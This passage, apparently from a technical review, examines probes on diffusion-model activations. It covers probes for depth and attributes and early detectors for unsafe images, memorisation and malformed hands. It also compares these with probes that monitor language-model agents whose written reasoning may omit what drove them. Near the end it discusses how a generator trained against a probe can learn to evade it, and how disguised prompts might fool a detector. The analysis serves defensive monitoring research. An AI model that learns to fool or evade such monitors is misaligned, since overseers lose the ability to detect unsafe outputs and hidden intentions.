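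Scoring a probe against noun ratings can penalise an accurate reading. Suppose people rate parrots as very colourful, and one seed produces a grey parrot. A probe that correctly reads grey from the latent gets a large error, while a probe that recognises only the word "parrot" gets a small one. If a picture's true value is the noun's rating plus a deviation $d$, a perfect reading of the picture has an error of $d$ when scored against the noun's rating.

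So the result is compatible with the denoiser computing layout and depth. The text encoding can supply the fact that bears are large and dangerous, but it can't determine where the bear stands, because it is the same for a seed that puts the bear by a river and a seed that puts it among trees. Any difference between the activations for those two pictures came from the noise, which the denoiser had to turn into a scene. "Visual decoder" is a fair name for that role if it includes determining the viewpoint, distance and arrangement.

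Braunstein and colleagues also found that "spatial" attributes were harder to predict than the rest, and inferred that Stable Diffusion represents spatial relationships poorly. But most of these attributes describe the typical size, shape or material of a kind of object, not how objects are arranged in a picture, so the finding doesn't bear on the depth results.

In a better test, people would rate each generated picture. Subtracting the noun's average rating would leave only what varies with the seed. A probe on the text encoding could not predict this variation, so a probe that predicted it from the activations would be using information specific to the picture. Braunstein and colleagues say that these ratings don't exist yet and that they plan to collect them.

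### Do the attributes group together as they do for people?

The same study also tests human likeness by checking whether probes link the same attributes that people's ratings do, such as being large and being heavy. Braunstein and colleagues call two attributes entangled if their ratings, or the weights of their probes, are more similar or more opposed than shuffling would produce. The table shows how often the ratings and probes differed on whether a pair was entangled. The last two columns give the number of components each probe used and the similarity needed to count as entangled, which is roughly $1.645/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ components.

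| Source of activations | Entangled only in the probes | Entangled only for people | Agreement | Components | Cosine similarity needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text encoder | 3.7% | 31.5% | 64.8% | about 120 | 0.15 |
| U-Net bottleneck | 10.1% | 19.0% | 70.9% | 600 to 1,100 | 0.05 to 0.07 |
| U-Net output | 20.2% | 4.0% | 75.8% | 1,550 to 1,950 | 0.04 |

(For the U-Net, the components are the range that the team searched.)

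Braunstein and colleagues interpret this to mean that CLIP separates attributes well and the diffusion process blurs them together. The different thresholds alone could produce much of that pattern, because with a 120-component probe, a pair's similarity must be nearly four times as high to count. Taken at face value, the table is also evidence against their main conclusion, since agreement with people is highest at the U-Net's output.

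### When the probe does the work

A powerful probe may compute an attribute that the model never made explicit. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a measure called selectivity to detect this. They trained probes to label parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. Then they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same one wherever the word occurs, and trained probes to predict those labels. The activations can't contain a rule for random labels, so a probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random one.

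A linear probe scored 97.2% on real labels and 71.2% on random ones, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The larger probe was only 0.1 points more accurate on real labels, but its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was more than 20 points lower. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its score on random labels to 80.6% with almost no loss of accuracy on real ones. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain probes, didn't reliably help.

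Pimentel and colleagues reject the worry that a probe "just learned the task". They argue that if a probe can learn the task from the activations, then the activations contain the information. That is right, but it doesn't show that the information is in a simple form. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a different difficulty, because its method scored 74.48% on random labels. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. Activations may encode a word's identity so clearly that a probe can easily learn even a random label for each word.

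Memorisation is a smaller danger for images, because most of the probes described earlier were tested on prompts that weren't in their training data. But a convolutional probe with millions of weights could still learn a general skill, such as working out depth from edges and textures, that carries over to new pictures. A random-label control would miss this. Belinkov's review mentions a more suitable remedy: reporting accuracy for probes of many sizes. If a linear probe is nearly as accurate as a large one, the large probe's extra capacity contributes little.

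Someone who only wants to drop bad images early doesn't need to know what a successful prediction shows about the model, and should use the most accurate probe that runs fast enough.

### Borrowed labels and stand-in attributes

When the labels come from a depth estimator, its random mistakes limit even a perfect probe's score. Its systematic mistakes are worse because the probe can learn them and have them counted as correct. The best check is a second labeller that wasn't used to train the probe, such as Depth Anything V2 in Konovalova and colleagues' work. Human labels avoid the problem, but to use them, Braunstein and colleagues gave up labels for individual pictures.

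Chen and colleagues filtered out corrupted and flat-looking pictures, so their accuracy is weak evidence of what the activations contain when the model is about to produce such a picture.

A probe's success is harder to interpret when attributes occur together. Sky is far away, faces are usually near, and the ground gets closer towards the bottom of the frame. A probe could therefore predict depth quite well by combining features for sky, face and ground, even if the model had no feature for depth. Chen and colleagues think it unlikely that their probes were detecting kinds of object instead of depth, because their pictures covered so many kinds. That variety makes the problem less likely, but sky and ground appear in many scenes, so a probe could still rely on them.

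In the noun study, the probes couldn't reliably predict four attributes from CLIP's output. Three had ratings that were nearly all the same, and the fourth was "Is it dense?" Braunstein and colleagues suspect that CLIP represents weight as roughly the same thing as size. Size would then be good enough to predict weight, but it wouldn't help with density, which is weight divided by size.

A probe for depth may rely on a stand-in, such as the kind of object shown. The usual remedy is to hold the stand-in constant by comparing pictures in which the same kind of object appears at different distances. Chen and colleagues came close to this by inserting copies of an object at increasing depths, but only in a few hand-made examples. Belinkov also describes experiments by Ravichander and colleagues with datasets in which a property was useless for the model's task. Probes could still predict it from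 the activations, so a model can pick up a property that its task doesn't require.

### Readable directions that do nothing

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that a linear probe can be accurate and still point in a direction that has almost no effect on the model. Their explanation takes one formula. Divide the activations into uncorrelated directions. The weight that a linear probe gives to one of them is

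$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where cov is the direction's covariance with the label, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the activations along it, $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the strength of the ridge penalty. Without a penalty, a direction along which the activations barely vary gets a huge weight from even a tiny accidental covariance. The penalty stops the divisor from approaching zero.

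They tested this on Llama-2-7B, using the birth years of named people. For example, they took the activation for someone born in the 1920s, replaced its component along the probe's direction with the value for someone born in the 1980s, and checked whether the model's answer moved to the 1980s.

| Direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe without a penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 |
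| Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Direction trained on the swaps themselves | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The most accurate probe was useless for changing the answer, since swapping with it left the error at 13.7, the same as with no swap. The reading errors were measured on the data used for fitting, which makes the probe without a penalty look more accurate than it is. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty that makes interventions work best rather than the one that gives the best predictions.

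Edits based on Chen and colleagues' foreground and depth directions moved objects, so those directions evidently can affect the image. But the edits kept adjusting the activations until the probe gave the desired reading, however large a change that took. Emneby and colleagues' swap uses only values that occur in real inputs. The same test would work in Stable Diffusion. Someone could generate two pictures, copy the depth component from the first to the second at every position, and see whether the second takes on the first's depth map. Success would be much stronger evidence that the denoiser normally uses that direction.

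### The deflationary reading

One could argue that these results were inevitable because a denoiser is trained to estimate the clean image. On this view, its activations must carry the features of that image, so finding them with a probe reveals nothing new.

For colour, this is almost literally true. The denoiser's final layer computes the noise estimate as weighted sums of the last activations. $\hat{x}_0$ is a weighted sum of the latent and that estimate, and approximate colour is a weighted sum of $\hat{x}_0$. The estimated colour is therefore a weighted sum of the latent and the last activations, whatever the network has learned. The argument also explains why predictions improve as the noise falls, and why they are possible with networks as different as U-Nets and transformers.

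The training objective doesn't include depth, and depth isn't a weighted sum of the four numbers at a latent position. Knowing the depth would probably still help a denoiser, since distance affects blur, the scale of textures and which object hides another. *Scaffold Then Internalize* (2026) gives some support for the general idea that high-level features help. It fed features from a separate vision network into a diffusion transformer, and denoising improved substantially. But those features wouldn't be available in a real run, and if they come from the clean picture, they reveal part of what the model has to predict. A good denoiser is therefore likely to represent features that are useful for denoising, but this result doesn't show that it must.

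The objective also doesn't require the denoiser to represent depth linearly. The denoiser could have spread depth across the activations in a way that only a large network could decode. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that the success of linear probes doesn't explain why deep non-linear networks should be linearly readable, and proposes that the architecture is responsible. In denoisers, a plausible explanation is that each attention layer begins by taking weighted sums of its input, so it can easily read a feature stored along one direction. If that is the reason, the linear form is a hint that later layers use the feature.

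The interventions are the hardest part to explain away. Since the output depends on the activations, the deflationary reading does predict that changing them will change the picture. It doesn't predict that a push along the direction found by a linear probe will put the object where the experimenter asked. (The clean result is less surprising, because the remaining steps can turn many rough layouts into a plausible picture.)

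The deflationary reading is therefore a good answer to anyone who treats decodability alone as a discovery, but it doesn't explain a simple direction that also controls the layout.

### Predicting an image and explaining it

Suppose a probe detects no bicycle in the clean-image estimate at step 25 of 50 and predicts that the finished picture won't have one. The prediction may well be right, but it doesn't explain the omission. The text encoder may have blended "bicycle" into "wall", the initial noise may have favored a bare wall, or other words may have received too much of the attention. To explain the omission, someone has to change one of these and see whether the bicycle comes back. Attend-and-Excite does this for attention, and its success is evidence about the cause that HEaD+'s accuracy can't provide.

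The layer where a probe predicts the output best may not be the layer where an edit changes it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at positions covering the objects changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from those positions, but replacing the activations no longer affected the answer.

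*Where to Look Is Not How to Fix* (2026) separates locating a failure from fixing it, for prompts such as one asking for a blue pizza. One diagnostic checks whether a simple model can rebuild the full prompt's encoding from the encodings of its parts. The other measures how much of the attention for "blue" falls on the region for "pizza". The study tests repairs separately, by editing either the text encoding or the cross-attention, and concludes that knowing where a failure occurs is not the same as knowing how to fix it.

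Konovalova and colleagues' weak results when steering with their edge probe fit the same pattern.

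## The case for reading intermediate state, and its limits

A safety filter only has to recognise an unsafe picture and stop the run, so it needs an accurate prediction but not an explanation or a way to repair the picture. Existing filters mostly check either the prompt or the finished picture. Checking the prompt takes little compute but can't show what a particular seed will produce, and checking the picture means waiting until the run is over.

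Liu, Zhang and Long (2025), in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, measured how much the seed matters. They used SDXL to generate ten pictures for each of the 4,703 prompts in I2P, a collection of risky prompts from real users. Only 32% of the pictures were unsafe (sexual or violent, for example), but 83% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe picture. If every prompt carried the same 32% risk per picture, 98% of them would have done so. So some prompts are riskier than others, but even an ideal prompt filter would have to block many harmless pictures or let many unsafe ones through.

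### Stopping an unsafe picture partway through

Liu and colleagues built a detector, Wukong, that reads activations at step 10, which would be 20% of the way through the 50 steps they give as usual. The denoiser runs normally until its last cross-attention layer. Wukong then uses that layer's weights to compute attention maps for seven category words, such as "violence", whether or not the prompt contains them. For each category, it averages the activations across positions, weighted by that category's map. A small trained network turns each average into a probability, and the run stops if any probability exceeds 0.5.

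In *Seeing It Before It Happens*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) check earlier, at step 5 of 50. They feed the denoiser's whole noise estimate into a five-layer network that classifies it as safe or unsafe.

Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) designed *FlowGuard* as a single detector for many generators, whose latents differ in shape and meaning. It first turns the noisy latent into a small picture with a weighted sum, much like the forum developer's preview matrix. A low-pass filter then blurs the picture to average out much of the noise, and an image classifier judges the result. They trained the classifier on nearly clean pictures first, then gradually added noisier ones, back to step 20 of 50. Each new generator needs its own weights for the sum, but these can be fitted with as few as 100 latents and their decoded pictures.

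| Detector | Sampling progress | Generators | Accuracy | Safe cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Huang and colleagues | 10% | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 92% | 17%, when set to catch 95% of unsafe cases |
| Liu and colleagues | about 20% | SDXL | 86% to 95% | not reported |
| Yang, Fan and colleagues | 40% | five used in training | 86% to 91% | 8% to 21% on four of them |
| Yang, Fan and colleagues | 40% | four others | 74% to 89% | 28% on Qwen-Image |

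FlowGuard's false-alarm rates follow from its precision, its recall and the number of test pictures. They cover only the five generators for which those figures are roughly consistent with the stated accuracy.

Liu and colleagues' recall figures seem to be averages of the recall for safe pictures and the recall for unsafe ones, rather than the share of unsafe pictures caught. For one rival method that applies a fixed threshold, recall equals AUC to four decimal places on all three datasets, as such an average would. If the figures are averages, the share of unsafe pictures missed and the share of safe pictures flagged add up to about 38% on I2P and 19% on the team's own dataset.

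False alarms matter a lot when unsafe pictures are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests would lead to an unsafe picture, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 16% of the rest (roughly FlowGuard's rates on FLUX.2). It would stop 45 unsafe pictures and 152 safe ones, so about three quarters of the stopped runs would be harmless. The false-alarm rate might be lower for ordinary requests, because the safe pictures in FlowGuard's test came from prompts selected for toxicity.

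The 92% in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yang, Huang and colleagues counted every I2P prompt as unsafe and every MS-COCO caption as safe, regardless of what the finished picture showed. Liu and colleagues found that about two thirds of the pictures from I2P prompts are harmless. A network could therefore score well by learning other differences between the two sources, such as digital art versus ordinary photographs. The detector's accuracy on I2P was 91% at step 5, fell to 81% at step 15 and returned to 90% only at the end. The drop is odd because unsafe content should become clearer with every step.

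The best argument for reading the state comes from disguised prompts. Attackers can replace words that a text filter would catch, but the generator still has to draw the unsafe picture, and this changes its activations. On prompts from three such attacks, Wukong's AUC was 0.83 to 0.92, while the best prompt filter's was 0.58 to 0.65. On the undisguised I2P prompts, the gap was much smaller, 0.88 against 0.82. However, these attacks targeted other safeguards, and someone who knew about Wukong could look for prompts that fool it too.

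A text classifier trained on Wukong's prompts and labels would be a fairer baseline than the general moderation tools in the comparison. It would show how much of Wukong's advantage comes from reading the intermediate state and how much from training on similar data.

### Checking the finished picture instead

Instead of reading intermediate state, a service can check the finished picture, which is clearer. In FlowGuard's own results, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.75 at the earliest step tested to 0.95 at the end of the run. Liu and colleagues claim in their abstract that their accuracy is comparable to that of picture filters, but they explain in an appendix that they didn't compare the two. They used a vision-language model to label the finished pictures, so a filter built from the same model would agree with those labels almost by definition.

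A final check adds little computation, because the service has to decode a safe picture anyway. Yang, Fan and colleagues report that their weighted sum cuts decoding time from 8.1 seconds to 0.2. But Liu and colleagues measured 0.46 seconds for one SDXL decoding, so the 8.1 seconds may include decoding at many steps.

Early detection saves time only on the runs it stops. By Liu and colleagues' timings, a full 50-step run takes about 7.9 seconds, and stopping at step 10 saves about 6.1 of them. The check adds 0.12 seconds to every run, so it breaks even when it stops about 2% of runs. If it stops 5%, it saves about 2% of total generation time.

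Stopping unsafe pictures early saves little compute for a service with few unsafe requests and more for one under heavy attack. Some providers may also not want certain pictures to exist even briefly on their servers, and only an early check can prevent that. Otherwise, a cautious design would use the early reading to decide which finished pictures need a closer look. This avoids blocking harmless pictures on weak evidence, but it saves no compute because every picture is finished.

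### Detecting copied training images

Some facts about a picture aren't visible in it, such as whether it is a near-exact copy of a training image. Generators sometimes produce such copies, and to identify one, a viewer would have to search the training set, which may be enormous or private.

*Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024) looks for copies in the difference between two noise estimates, one made with the prompt and one without it:

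$$\Delta_t=\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,\text{prompt})-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

An unusually large difference is a sign of memorisation. Classifier-free guidance already computes both estimates at every step, so the measurement costs almost nothing.

The formula for the clean-image estimate shows why this should work. Solving it for the noise estimate and subtracting gives

$$\Delta_t=\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\big(\hat{x}_0^{\text{without}}-\hat{x}_0^{\text{with}}\big)$$

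At a given noise level, the size of $\Delta_t$ is therefore proportional to the distance between the two clean-image estimates. Early in a run with an ordinary prompt, both estimates are blurred averages and not very far apart. If the model has memorised one image for the prompt, the estimate with the prompt is close to that image from the start, while the estimate without the prompt is still a blur. The distance is then usually larger.

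*How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) bounds how far the result can be from the training image, assuming ideal noise estimates. The bound depends on how probable that image is given the noisy latent, both with and without the prompt.

*The Devil is in the Prompts* (2025) applies the measure to generated chest X-rays, where a copy could expose a real patient's scan. It finds that traces of de-identification (the removal of personal details from medical records) left in the prompts increase the risk of memorisation. It also notes that a memorised prompt gives nearly identical pictures for every seed, because the result depends almost entirely on the text.

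Memorisation can also be detected from the outputs alone, by generating several pictures from different seeds and checking whether they match. The internal measure takes less compute because it needs only one run, but it doesn't provide evidence that outputs could never provide. Neither test proves copying, since a prompt for a plain black square should also produce nearly the same picture every time. Only a comparison with the training data can distinguish such a case from a copy.

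*Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (2026) argues that measures based on size fail late in the run. When little noise remains, an image's probability changes much faster in some directions than in others, which is what "anisotropy" refers to. Size alone then leaves out something important. If $a$ and $b$ are the estimates with and without the prompt, and $\theta$ is the angle between them, then

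$$\lVert a-b\rVert^2=\lVert a\rVert^2+\lVert b\rVert^2-2\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert\cos\theta$$

Two long estimates at a small angle can give the same size as two short ones at a large angle, so the paper's measure includes the angle at low noise levels. This criticism does not rule out using size earlier in the run, when a warning would save the most time.

### Detecting impossible pictures

A hand with seven fingers is a different kind of failure, because it resembles nothing in the training data. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) argues that such pictures arise when a sampling run ends between two groups of training images.

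Aithal and colleagues first trained a model on single numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3. It sometimes produced numbers in the gaps between the clusters, where there was no training data. The earlier example of a picture with one value, +1 or −1, helps explain this. Its ideal clean-image estimate is $\tanh(\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,x/(1-\bar\alpha))$, which becomes almost a vertical jump at $x=0$ near the end of the run. A neural network learns a smoother curve, so values close to zero get an estimate partway between −1 and +1. When the researchers replaced the network with the exact formula for their three clusters, the numbers in the gaps disappeared.

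On the steep part of the curve, a small change in the current value causes a large change in the estimate. The estimate should therefore keep moving when an ordinary run would have settled. Aithal and colleagues measure this with the variance of the estimate over a chosen window of steps:

$$V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{window}}\big(\hat{x}_{0,t}-m\big)^2$$

where $n$ is the length of the window in steps, $\hat{x}_{0,t}$ is the estimate at step $t$, and $m$ is the average of the estimates over the window.

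| Data | Impossible samples removed | Good samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in three clusters | 95% | 98% |
| Points in a grid of 25 clusters | 96% | 95% |
| Simple shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

In the shapes test, each training image had at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, and a picture counted as impossible if it had two of the same shape. The window ran from timestep 850 to 700 of 1,000, which is 15% to 30% of the way through if the timesteps count down, as they do elsewhere in the paper. For the clustered data, the measure used only the last 15 to 20 steps, so it couldn't save much computation.

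The test on hands is the closest to a realistic case, and its results are clearly worse. Aithal and colleagues labelled about 130 generated hands, 40 of them with missing or extra fingers. At the reported rates, the measure flags 32 of the faulty hands and about 17 of the 88 good ones. These models took no text prompts, and the hands appeared against a plain white background. In a busy scene, a finger takes up little of the picture, so changes elsewhere could easily hide its effect on the variance.

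Here too, a person can see the fault in the finished picture, and a program that counts fingers could detect it. Unlike such a program, the variance measure needs no definition of a correct hand. Aithal and colleagues conclude that diffusion models "know when they hallucinate", but an unstable estimate only shows that the calculation hasn't settled. The estimate could also vary for harmless reasons, such as when the model is working out a detailed texture.

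### Probes on language models

Cui and colleagues say Diffusion Probe extends to images a technique that researchers already use on language models. One of their examples is *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), which uses probes to identify conversations where a lot is at stake.

Probing a diffusion model is partly comparable to probing a language model. Both models compute activations anyway, so a small probe adds little computation. In both, a probe can use information that rewording the prompt doesn't hide, as Wukong's results on disguised prompts illustrate. Either probe can also rely on a feature that only correlates with the target, or read a direction in the activations that has no effect on the output.

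Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read that text, but it may leave out something that affected the answer. A probe doesn't depend on the written reasoning, so it could reveal the omitted factor. This additional reason to read a language model's activations mostly doesn't apply to image generators, which usually give no account of what they are doing.

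The outputs of image models and language models also differ. A viewer can inspect a finished picture whole and see any violence in it. A language model working as an agent may edit a file, send a message and run a program, and each action may look harmless to someone who doesn't know its purpose, which may never appear in any single output. Memorisation is the nearest equivalent in images, because the problem is the picture's origin, and the picture itself can look ordinary.

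Denoising steps also differ from a language model's steps. Each denoising step revises the same picture, and the clean-image estimate gives a rough draft of the whole picture, whereas a half-finished answer from a language model contains only the first half. If the language model is carrying out a plan, later steps may do something that the earlier ones gave no sign of. Stopping an agent early may prevent irreversible actions, while stopping a picture at step 10 prevents one bad output.

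Probes are much easier to test on image generators than on agents, because the finished picture shows within seconds whether the prediction was right. An agent's purpose may never be revealed, which would leave no correct label to check the probe against. Predicting pictures successfully is therefore encouraging for the general method, but it is weak evidence that a probe can detect hidden intentions.

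### Unfamiliar prompts and new generators

A probe learns its labeller's mistakes, and can also learn its labeller's policy. Yang, Fan and colleagues had a vision-language model label FlowGuard's training pictures, with instructions to mark a picture unsafe "if any reasonable doubt exists", but had people label the test pictures. A detector trained on such cautious labels would probably flag some pictures that people consider safe, so the instruction may explain part of the false-alarm rate.

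Accuracy also depends on how closely the prompts resemble those used in training. Liu and colleagues trained Wukong on prompts written by a language model. Its error rate was 5.5% on new prompts of the same kind but 14.2% on I2P's prompts from real users, even though the generator was the same. Real requests also change over time, so a service would need to keep testing its detector on recent ones.

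Detection also gets worse when the generator changes. For each generator it hadn't seen in training, FlowGuard used separate latent-to-picture weights but kept the same classifier. It caught 87% of the unsafe pictures from Qwen-Image and 85% of those from Z-Image, but only 66% from SDXL and 65% from Stable Diffusion 3.5. So a detector can transfer without new safety labels, but its performance needs checking on each new generator. Wukong is harder to transfer because it uses weights from a U-Net's cross-attention layer, and Liu and colleagues leave transformer denoisers to future work.

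### Training a generator against its own probe

Cui and colleagues also use Diffusion Probe to help train the generator, by choosing training samples for a reinforcement learning method called Flow-GRPO. Flow-GRPO generates several pictures from one prompt, scores them, and adjusts the generator to make pictures like the better ones more likely. To save time, they use the probe to sort unfinished runs as promising or unpromising, which cuts the number of sampling steps from six to two. They report that the share of useful training samples rose by 40% and that the generator's PickScore rose faster and more smoothly than without the probe.

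They don't report how accurate the probe was on the generator after this training. There is reason to check. Suppose a picture's quality is $a$, and good pictures also tend to have some harmless by-product $b$, such as a plain background. A probe might learn

$$p = 0.6\,a + 0.4\,b$$

On the original generator, $a$ and $b$ rise together, so $p$ predicts quality well. Suppose the generator is then trained to make pictures with a high $p$. If it is easier to make backgrounds plainer than to make pictures better, $b$ may rise by 2 while $a$ stays the same. The reading then goes up by 0.8 with no gain in quality, because the probe's weights are unchanged but $a$ and $b$ no longer rise together.

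A concentrated attention map often precedes a good picture, but a generator trained to improve its Diffusion Probe score might learn to concentrate its attention without drawing the object any better. This risk depends on how strongly the training rewards that score. Choosing among ten seeds carries much less of this risk, because the generator is unchanged and would have made every candidate anyway.

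*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a probe throughout reinforcement learning in place of a slower system, which decodes the clean-image estimate and scores it for nudity and other unsafe content. The probe is first trained to predict that score from the undecoded estimate, on runs without any prior intervention. Reinforcement learning may make later runs less like the ones the probe was trained on. Occasionally comparing the probe's scores with the slower system's would show whether they still agree.

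Two results described earlier suggest how such optimisation can fail. Konovalova and colleagues got only weak steering from an edge probe, and in *Are we really tilting?* a neon sign's score rose while the word stayed wrong. The sign's score came from a model judging pictures rather than from a probe, but the problem is the same. Neither experiment measured how a probe's accuracy changes while a generator trains against it.

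Optimising against an internal reading doesn't always make it unreliable, at least when the optimisation is moderate. Konovalova and colleagues trained against a frozen depth probe, and a separate depth estimator confirmed that this improved the finished pictures. Aithal and colleagues repeatedly trained new models on the output of earlier ones, each time using their variance measure to discard suspect samples. On the grid of points and the simple shapes, impossible samples stayed rarer over successive generations than with random discarding.

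Both of those experiments judged their results by a measure other than the reading they had optimised. A developer who trains against a safety probe could do the same by keeping a second detector out of training and having people label a sample of the new pictures. If the probe raises fewer alarms after training but the second detector does not, the generator has probably learned to evade the probe rather than to stop producing unsafe content.
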